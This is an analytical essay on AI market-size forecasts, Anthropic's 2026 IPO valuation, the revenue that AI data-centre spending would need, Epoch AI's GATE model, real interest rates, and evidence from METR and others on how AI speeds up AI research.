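The $15.7 trillion is extra GDP, not sales. PwC called it the "biggest commercial opportunity" in today's economy and offered to help clients take advantage of it.

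Research firms make money by selling forecasts. The report that put the AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002 cost $3,750. One such firm, INPUT, relied heavily on interviews with companies that sold AI, which had good reason to sound confident.

Investment banks earn fees when companies sell shares. The banks that handled Uber's share sale, with Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs listed first, received $106.2 million. Less than four weeks after the date of Uber's prospectus, Goldman Sachs' *The Future of Mobility* (2019) described a "$7tn+ Addressable Market", though it also warned of competition, regulation and rising labour costs. The analyst behind Software Memories admits earning such fees in the 1980s by steering people towards AI ventures that lost money.

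Researchers can have a financial stake too. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded two expert-system companies, co-wrote a 1983 book warning that Japan was about to overtake America in AI. According to Phillips, the book helped direct money into AI research, although the fear proved unfounded.

A forecaster's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check how they reached their number, but it doesn't make the number wrong. In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies had the most to gain from optimism, yet their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'. Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors already treat a huge TAM as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from a company's contracts and products, while small investors are more likely to take the number at face value.

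### Where the errors lie

In most of these cases the need was real. People traveled the miles that Uber counted, and office workers needed desks. Uber's estimate was wrong about the price and the share of each fare the company could keep, and WeWork's left out the cost of providing the desks. The forecasts for expert systems were wrong about how soon customers would buy and from whom. If AI follows the same pattern, a market estimate will be most reliable about how much work people want done, and least reliable about when they will buy it and what share the seller will get.

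These cases can show that each kind of error happens, but not how often, because they are famous for how large the errors were. Uber and WeWork filed to go public within months of each other, when investors were unusually willing to fund companies that lost money. Amazon is even less typical. In October 1999, Morgan Stanley's Mary Meeker was tracking 199 internet stocks with combined sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion, and very few of those companies outgrew their original market as Amazon did.

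A fairer test would choose the forecasts before anyone knew the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022, on subjects including AI, climate change and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, whereas in Todd's selection the experts did better. An equivalent test of market estimates would take every prospectus from a single year and compare the claimed market with the company's revenue a decade later, including the companies that had failed by then.

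## How much investment these prospects justify

An investor who wants to buy part of an AI company has to turn a yearly market into the value today of one company's profits. The simplest way is to multiply a chain of guesses. Starting from Anthropic's figure for knowledge work,

$40 trillion × 5% share × 20% margin × 20 years' profit × 25% chance of success = $2 trillion

If the company succeeds, it takes in $2 trillion a year and keeps $400 billion as profit. At 20 times annual profit, it is worth $8 trillion, so a one-in-four chance of success is worth $2 trillion. Multiplying profit by 20 is a shortcut for discounting, and gives the right price for a permanent income when the discount rate is five percentage points higher than the growth rate.

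Each guess is defensible, but so is a figure half as large. With a 2.5% share of the same $40 trillion market, a 10% margin, ten years of profit and a 12.5% chance of success, the result is $125 billion, a sixteenth of the original $2 trillion. The $2 trillion estimate also depends on immediate success. If the profits start ten years from now, a 10% discount rate reduces it to about $770 billion.

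### What investors paid for Anthropic

Before Anthropic's first share sale, people familiar with the plans expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. That price valued the company at $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

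| 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 4 December | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

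Anthropic's share price rose 71% in nine days, from the November low reported in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* to the December price in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. The MarketBeat article links the recent rise partly to Anthropic's work on encryption weaknesses, but the long-run market for AI can hardly have changed that much in nine days. Index funds, which buy shares without forming a view of that market, may also buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

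The most detailed public valuation comes from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. He expects the market for AI products to be at least $5 trillion a year, and he expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $1 trillion by 2036, about a fifth of that market. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he reasons that cheap, often open models might earn a profit margin of 10% and the best models 40%. If three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from the best models, its average margin is 32.5%, which he lowers to 27.5% to allow for regulation. Using a discount rate of 9.74%, he values the company at $1.475 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*.

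A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. A margin of 27.5% on $1 trillion of revenue is $275 billion, or about $206 billion after tax at 25%. Twenty times that profit is $4.1 trillion in 2036, which is worth $1.6 trillion today when discounted at 9.74% a year.

In Damodaran's most optimistic other scenario, with revenue of $1.5 trillion, a 40% margin and cheaper compute, Anthropic would be worth $4.04 trillion. With revenue of $200 billion, low margins and expensive compute, its equity would be worth minus $373 billion, so it would not survive. He later lowered his main estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because data centres and compute were becoming more expensive and he expected regulation to reduce profits more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. His valuation treats the company's compute leases as nearly $500 billion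 of debt. Growth of 31% a year from the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion would be enough for Anthropic to reach $1 trillion in revenue. The same article suggests that revenue has to keep doubling, but that is true for the first few years at most.

Most of Damodaran's critics said his discount rate was too low for such a risky company. He replied that they should argue about revenue and margins instead, according to NDTV Profit's *Ashwath Damodaran Defends $1.48 Trillion Anthropic Valuation*. He is right that revenue matters more, but in the short calculation above, raising the rate to 12% would reduce the company's value to $0.9 trillion, because buyers in 2036 would pay less per dollar of profit and that price would be worth less today. Readers who sent him their own estimates valued the company at around $1 trillion.

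Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects such valuations altogether. He doubts that anyone can say what the AI industry will look like in five years, so correct arithmetic can't make up for unreliable inputs. He jokes that the gap between a value of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether profits grow by 3% or 3.5% forever. At Damodaran's discount rate, that difference in growth changes the value of the distant profits by only 8%. The large gaps come from guesses about revenue and margins, which supports Phalippou's doubts about the inputs.

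Stockbrokers' analysts also start from much less than $40 trillion. Needham, an investment bank, assumes that AI can address a tenth of a $56 trillion world labour market, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*. Oppenheimer expects a market of $5.3 trillion by 2030, and Anthropic revenue of $275 billion in 2028 with an operating margin above 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. That implies an operating profit of at least $55 billion. Gerut (2026) calculates in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that, at the average price-to-earnings ratio of the Nasdaq 100, a value of $2 trillion requires a net profit of $59 billion to $79 billion a year. So even in 2028, on an optimistic forecast, buyers would be paying mostly for later growth.

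Comparisons with older companies depend on which measure of revenue the analyst uses. Amazon went public at about 28 times its previous year's revenue and Uber at about 7 times, according to R&D World. Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation was 240 times its 2025 revenue, 31 times its revenue for the last twelve months, and 16 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter.

### The revenue that the build-out needs

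Sceptical analysts usually work in the opposite direction, from what companies are spending on data centres to how much customers would have to pay for AI to make the spending worthwhile.

Early in 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion, while Microsoft was spending at a rate of about $150 billion a year. Amazon has raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. Together these figures come to about $675 billion, or 0.6% of world GDP, although Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and delivery.

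David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published the best-known revenue test, *AI's $600B Question*, in 2024. He started from a forecast that Nvidia would be selling data-centre chips at a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. Chips make up about half the cost of running a data centre, so he doubled the figure. He doubled it again because the companies that rent the computing power need a gross margin of about 50%:

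$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Nvidia's total sales were $215.9 billion in its last financial year, so the same calculation now gives $864 billion. Customers spend nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI, less than a quarter of that.

The test is too strict while spending is growing quickly, because chips bought this year will also generate revenue in later years. Nvidia's sales over its last five financial years total about $461 billion. If each year's chips last five years, the yearly cost is $92 billion and the required revenue is about $370 billion. AI revenue would then have to double rather than quadruple. But if Nvidia's sales stay at their current level, the requirement will rise to $864 billion within five years. The test also leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and benefits that don't appear as AI sales, such as better-targeted advertising on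 Facebook.

In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain expected the industry to need $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. Cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue this way, so the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion a year. Bain thought the industry would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. The four largest companies have already passed $500 billion, and at the same ratio their $675 billion would require $2.7 trillion in revenue.

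JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that earning a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of extra revenue a year indefinitely, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user. That estimate may be too low. The bank put the cost of the whole build-out at more than $5 trillion, and a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which would leave about $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and replacement chips.

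| Test | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Sequoia's method, 2024 | $600 billion |
| Sequoia's method, Nvidia's latest yearly sales | $864 billion |
| The same, with chips spread over five years | $370 billion |
| JPMorgan, 10% return on investment through 2030 | $650 billion |
| Bain, 2030 | $2 trillion |

Share prices imply a similar requirement. Damodaran calculated that Nvidia would need sales of about $590 billion a year by 2030 to justify its late-2025 share price, according to Blockworks' *The incredible, incomprehensible, possibly impossible world of trillion-dollar tech valuations*. By Cahn's method, Nvidia's customers would then need AI revenue of about $2.4 trillion a year.

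All of these amounts are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $151 billion in late November. Two more years of growth at that rate would take them past even Bain's figure. The tests show that investors need the growth to continue for several years, but don't rule that out.

### Anthropic's commitments and its suppliers' money

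Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run as late as 2045. Earlier reports gave lower totals because they used earlier filings and counted different things. A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion with six partners. MarketWatch's October total of $807 billion included spending that Anthropic might never make, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out.

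Only $69.8 billion falls due within a year. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 59 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, paying $69.8 billion would require $118 billion of revenue over the year, 74% more than Anthropic's current rate. Later payments are larger. The five biggest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At the same ratio, that would require $175 billion of annual revenue, a little less than the $190 billion to $200 billion forecast for 2028 that Euronext says underlies Anthropic's valuation.

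Anthropic's current business gives some reason for confidence. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $2.4 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on serving customers. Most of its compute went to training, research and its own use of Claude. It could cut those costs in an emergency, though it would fall behind if it did so for long. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected another $104.8 billion from its share sales. Together, these sums are more than three times the first year's commitments.

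Much of the money for the build-out comes from the companies that sell the equipment. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public sale, about a quarter of the $107 billion it raised. Critics call this circular financing because Anthropic will spend much of the money on chips and computing power from the same companies. The investments also increase the suppliers' reported profits. Gerut reports that a large part of Amazon's $62.6 billion net income in the second quarter of 2026 came from pre-tax gains of $53.4 billion, mainly on its stake in Anthropic.

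Suppliers also guarantee debt. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom would probably lose one of its largest customers at the same time.

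In a separate deal, Anthropic can pay Broadcom for some leases with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, and so is less able to pay, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that supplier guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

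Rating agencies place Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi. Lenders can lose everything if the company fails but gain nothing extra if it becomes the world's most valuable, so they care much more about bad outcomes than shareholders do. Damodaran thinks young companies without profits shouldn't borrow at all.

### GATE and the case for $25 trillion

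Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which the world should spend far more on AI. The model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a loop with three steps. First, investment buys chips, data centres and research, which increase the world's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Second, this compute automates work, both by training bigger models, which can do more kinds of task, and by running more copies, which gives each automated task more "digital workers". Third, digital workers, people and machines produce output together, and part of that output pays for more compute.

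GATE's default settings, like Jones and Tonetti's model, treat tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Even so, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, because a country can build digital workers much faster than it can raise and train people.

With these settings, the best AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute this result mainly to the value of human work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so spending enormous sums to automate their work sooner can be worthwhile.

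As a rough calculation, suppose spending $25 trillion now brings full automation forward by one year, from eleven years away to ten, and that the extra year is worth $50 trillion. At a 5% discount rate, the gain is worth $31 trillion today and justifies the spending, but at 10% it is worth only $19 trillion, so the world loses money. If investors keep only 2.2% of the gain, Nordhaus's average for past innovations, they should pay no more than $0.7 trillion even at the lower rate, which is about what the four largest companies are spending in 2026.

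GATE has no such investors. A single planner makes all the decisions and tries to maximise everyone's consumption over time. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete. The $25 trillion is therefore an estimate of how much investment would be good for society if the model were right, not of how much a company could spend and recover.

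Potlogea and Ho tested whether real investment is so much lower because developers capture only part of the value of their research. Adding this effect barely changed the result, but it covers only spillovers from research. The planner still counts the full benefit of every data centre, including what customers would keep as consumer surplus, so the test leaves out the main reason why private investors might hold back.

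Uncertainty has a larger effect. When the model's investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and developers also ignore much of the value of their research, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still more than 20 times the share that the four largest companies now spend.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons for the gap. Investors may expect regulation, or heavy taxes on AI profits. Nobody knows how much it will cost to automate physical work. People may also dislike unfamiliar risks, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. Investors may also see mistakes in the model that its designers have missed. Potlogea and Ho can't say which reason matters most, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

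Critics have found several possible mistakes in GATE. In the model, AI can replace workers in every task without any spending on robots, which its designers acknowledge is unrealistic. A reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published praised the model but objected that it keeps the relationship between people and AI fixed, when an AI that starts as an expert's assistant may later replace the expert. The reviewer also noted that the model's planner does not account for possible harms, such as dangerous weapons and political instability, which could make slower development better for society.

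The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin are harsher in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They object that Epoch AI chose the curve linking compute to automation without much evidence, and that the model applies the same elasticity to every pair of tasks, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. With its default settings, the model predicts world growth of 23% in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of that at around one in a thousand, because output would have to rise that fast on average across the whole economy, including housing and mines where people dig by hand. Potlogea and Ho also consider the prediction extremely unlikely. Because the model is so far off about growth within two years, it is weak evidence about how much to invest in the first year.

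### Whether investing too little is the greater risk

Executives defend the spending with simpler arguments. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of investing too much, since it could use spare data centres for other things. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Anthropic tells investors that demand for advanced AI will probably exceed supply and that access to compute will be the main limit on the industry.

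Anthropic's results give this argument some support. Damodaran lists a shortage of compute among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, so more capacity would probably have brought in more revenue. The argument is also reasonable if the market leader earns very large profits and latecomers earn little. A company with $100 billion of yearly profit from an existing business could rationally spend a year's profit to avoid a 10% chance of losing that business for good.

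It is stronger still if a company can spend in stages. Suppose a $400 billion data-centre programme has a 25% chance of earning $1 trillion, in today's money, and otherwise earns nothing. Spending everything at once loses $150 billion on average. If the company can instead spend $50 billion to find out whether the technology works, and the other $350 billion only if it does, the average result is

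25% × ($1,000 billion − $350 billion) − $50 billion = $112.5 billion

The same technology with the same odds has become a good investment because the company can stop.

Anthropic can stop only some of its spending. About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If it uses less than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Only the deal with Elon Musk's companies was largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. Suppliers want firm contracts because they have to build the data centres first, so a flexible deal would probably cost more or give Anthropic lower priority than other customers.

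In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A large cloud company can survive such a mistake much more easily because it has other profits and other customers for its machines. Pichai's argument therefore works better for Alphabet than for Anthropic.

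The argument also fails when many companies act on it at once. Suppose the leader's prize is worth $1 trillion and five equally good companies each spend $300 billion to win it. Each has a one-in-five chance, worth $200 billion, so each loses $100 billion on average. Together they spend $1.5 trillion for a prize of $1 trillion. A company might still be right to fear dropping out, particularly if it would also lose its existing business. The prize also shrinks if several companies reach the same level and compete on price.

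A railway or fibre-optic cable built too early can still be useful twenty years later, but an AI chip has only a few years to earn back its cost, so the mistake is harder to undo. Suppose a chip costs $100 and earns $30 in rent in its first year, after running costs. If the rent stays constant, the chip earns $150 over five years. If the rent falls by 20% a year, it earns only $101, leaving the investor about $1 of profit before discounting. Specialised chips can also be harder to rent to someone else. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that this risk is greater for the Google chips Broadcom makes than for Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

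### Whether it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more than an asset's future profits can justify, often because they expect to sell it to others for more. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, investors' estimates of its worth fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a company briefing and a one-day fall of 6.4% in the Nasdaq 100, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. In a study of 32 of the largest share sales ever, more than half of the companies lost at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

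Neither fact proves that the price is too high. A company that could be worth $4 trillion or nothing should have a volatile share price. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), sees the recent weakness of chip and infrastructure shares as a sign that the market is moving from buying compute at any cost to judging its results.

Potlogea and Ho argue that if the GATE model is even roughly right, current investment in AI is too low and talk of a bubble is mistaken. But if competition passes nearly all of AI's value to customers, shareholders can overpay for their stakes even when society as a whole is investing too little.

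### What interest rates imply

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about both AI and which companies will profit from it. Interest rates measure more directly how fast investors expect the whole economy to grow. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real rates (interest rates after inflation) should be high if people expect AI to transform the economy soon.

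Someone who expects to be ten times richer in fifteen years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Companies will also want to borrow more if they expect new machines to be very productive. Both push up interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule, if people discount the future by 1% a year and their aversion to uneven consumption over time is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Chow and his co-authors also find that countries with higher real rates have tended to grow faster afterwards. In 2023 they concluded from the low level of rates that markets did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within about thirty years.

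The yields on inflation-protected US government bonds are a measure of real interest rates. The 30-year yield rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. Damodaran wrote in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, in October 2026, that rates were rising. Some of the increase could reflect AI, including companies' borrowing for data centres, but government deficits and other risks also raise rates. A real rate of 2.5% is far below what the Ramsey rule implies for growth of 10% or more.

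Anyone who disagrees with market prices can bet against them. If the real rate rose from 2.5% to 5%, a new 30-year bond would lose 38% of its value, and an investor who had sold it short would profit. Chow and his co-authors see this as a reason to take market prices seriously. But the bet could take many years to pay off, and most investors can't wait that long.

Low long-term rates are also consistent with a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the appropriate real rate for the next 30 years is 3%, and a 10% chance that growth takes off at once and the rate is 23%. The probability-weighted average rate is 5%, but a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would yield only 3.4%. The payment is worth almost nothing today if growth takes off, so a 10% chance of take-off lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which barely changes the yield when spread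 over 30 years. With a 50% chance of take-off, the yield would be 5.4%. Current rates are therefore strong evidence that bond investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested the theory another way, by measuring how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, were less likely.

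Both readings imply a strange reaction to a better AI model. Investors might have expected an even better one, and with so few releases over two years, other news could have affected yields. The standard model also treats everyone as one average person. Workers who fear that AI threatens their wages may save more, and the supply of savings would grow further if most of the gains went to people who already save much of their income. Either effect would lower interest rates even if investors expected AI to make the economy grow faster.

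## How investment speeds up AI development

Investment in AI affects how soon human-level AI arrives and who profits from it. Investors who expect large profits fund AI companies, which spend the money on compute and researchers to produce better models. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and leads investors to expect still larger profits. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

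### From capital to models and back

Contracts and accounts show fairly precisely how money becomes compute. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had raised, according to thezvi. Suppliers want a customer that can pay before they start building data centres, and so far the money has probably helped most by reassuring them. Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX were due to rise under expanded agreements from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrived, which Anthropic expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

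Customers now supply much of the money for compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and took in $4.6 billion in revenue, so investors covered the difference. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue more than covered the cost of compute. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it grew at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year, but that pace didn't last. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about fivefold between the start of the year and late November.

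It is harder to measure how much compute improves models. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Models have clearly improved over the same period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four months. But companies also hired more researchers, found better training methods and collected better data, so compute's contribution has to be inferred.

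The link between better models and revenue looks strong. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers want the newest model, but many of them are switching from the previous one, so each new model adds less revenue than this figure suggests. The loop can also reverse. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, investors lowered their estimates of the company's value.

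### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second feedback loop operates inside the labs: when AI does part of the research, each better model speeds up work on the next one. The limit of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and trains its own successor without human help. No lab has reached that point, but according to thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic's prospectus describes "closing the loop" as the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

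The best outside evidence on this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. AI companies give it access to their models but do not pay it for this work. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff, but did not try the unreleased models.

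METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

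The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, and that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would exaggerate the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

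Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

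METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the factor just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

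### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research employees estimated that they produced four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI. By October, the average answer in informal polls was 12 times. These estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

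Even accurate answers would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast, because ideas need testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms and training methods rather than larger training runs. R&D compute is the computing power researchers use to test their ideas.

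| Research labour | Speed of progress if R&D compute stays the same | Speed of progress if R&D compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 12 times |

The fourfold estimate from March seems to match METR's doubling only if all progress comes from software. Models also improve through larger training runs, whose growth METR found had not sped up. If larger runs accounted for half of past progress, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double. By the formula, this would take more than seven times as much research labour with no extra R&D compute, or three times as much of both.

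Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase both its researchers' speed and its R&D compute, since faster researchers can use more compute. Counting the extra R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. On this view, much of the apparent effect of AI research comes from investment. The two causes are hard to separate, though, since Anthropic may have bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster.

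Anthropic's own measures show that AI does much of the work, but they don't show how much faster the company progresses as a result. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader of an essay by Thomas Kwa explains the gap by noting that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project still needs the same mix of both, faster coding could at most double their output. Any increase in code beyond that must be extra code per project.

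AI is strongest when the goal is clear. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Its best model made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI's judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate AI preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But the test included only cases where the researcher was known to have chosen badly.

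In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. Such an index has no standard method, and using AI to rate AI's work carries risks, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

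Simply extending these trends suggests that AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Even then, progress might not become explosive. If AI did all the research and an improvement let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, progress would become about 1.5 times as fast without extra compute for experiments. The next improvement of the same size would then arrive sooner only if it took less than 1.5 times as much research as the last, and nobody knows whether it would.

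### Russell's magnet

In his 2024 talk, Stuart Russell compared the value of human-level AI to a magnet whose pull increases with every step towards it, making it "harder and harder to stop, harder and harder to change direction". The pull could increase even if the prize stays the same size, because a nearer prize is discounted less. The table shows the present value of a $1 trillion prize at a discount rate of 10%, with illustrative odds.

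| Years until the prize | Chance of winning it | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | $15 billion |
| 10 | 30% | $116 billion |
| 3 | 60% | $451 billion |

A company at the last stage could justify spending 30 times as much as one at the first. But investors decide how much to spend based on the value they expect to keep, which may be a tiny fraction of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate.

The potential market for human-level AI attracts investment only while people believe in progress towards it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had achieved much less than its supporters had promised, and Britain cut its funding sharply. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers. Human-level AI would have been enormously valuable in both periods, but investors and governments no longer thought it was close.

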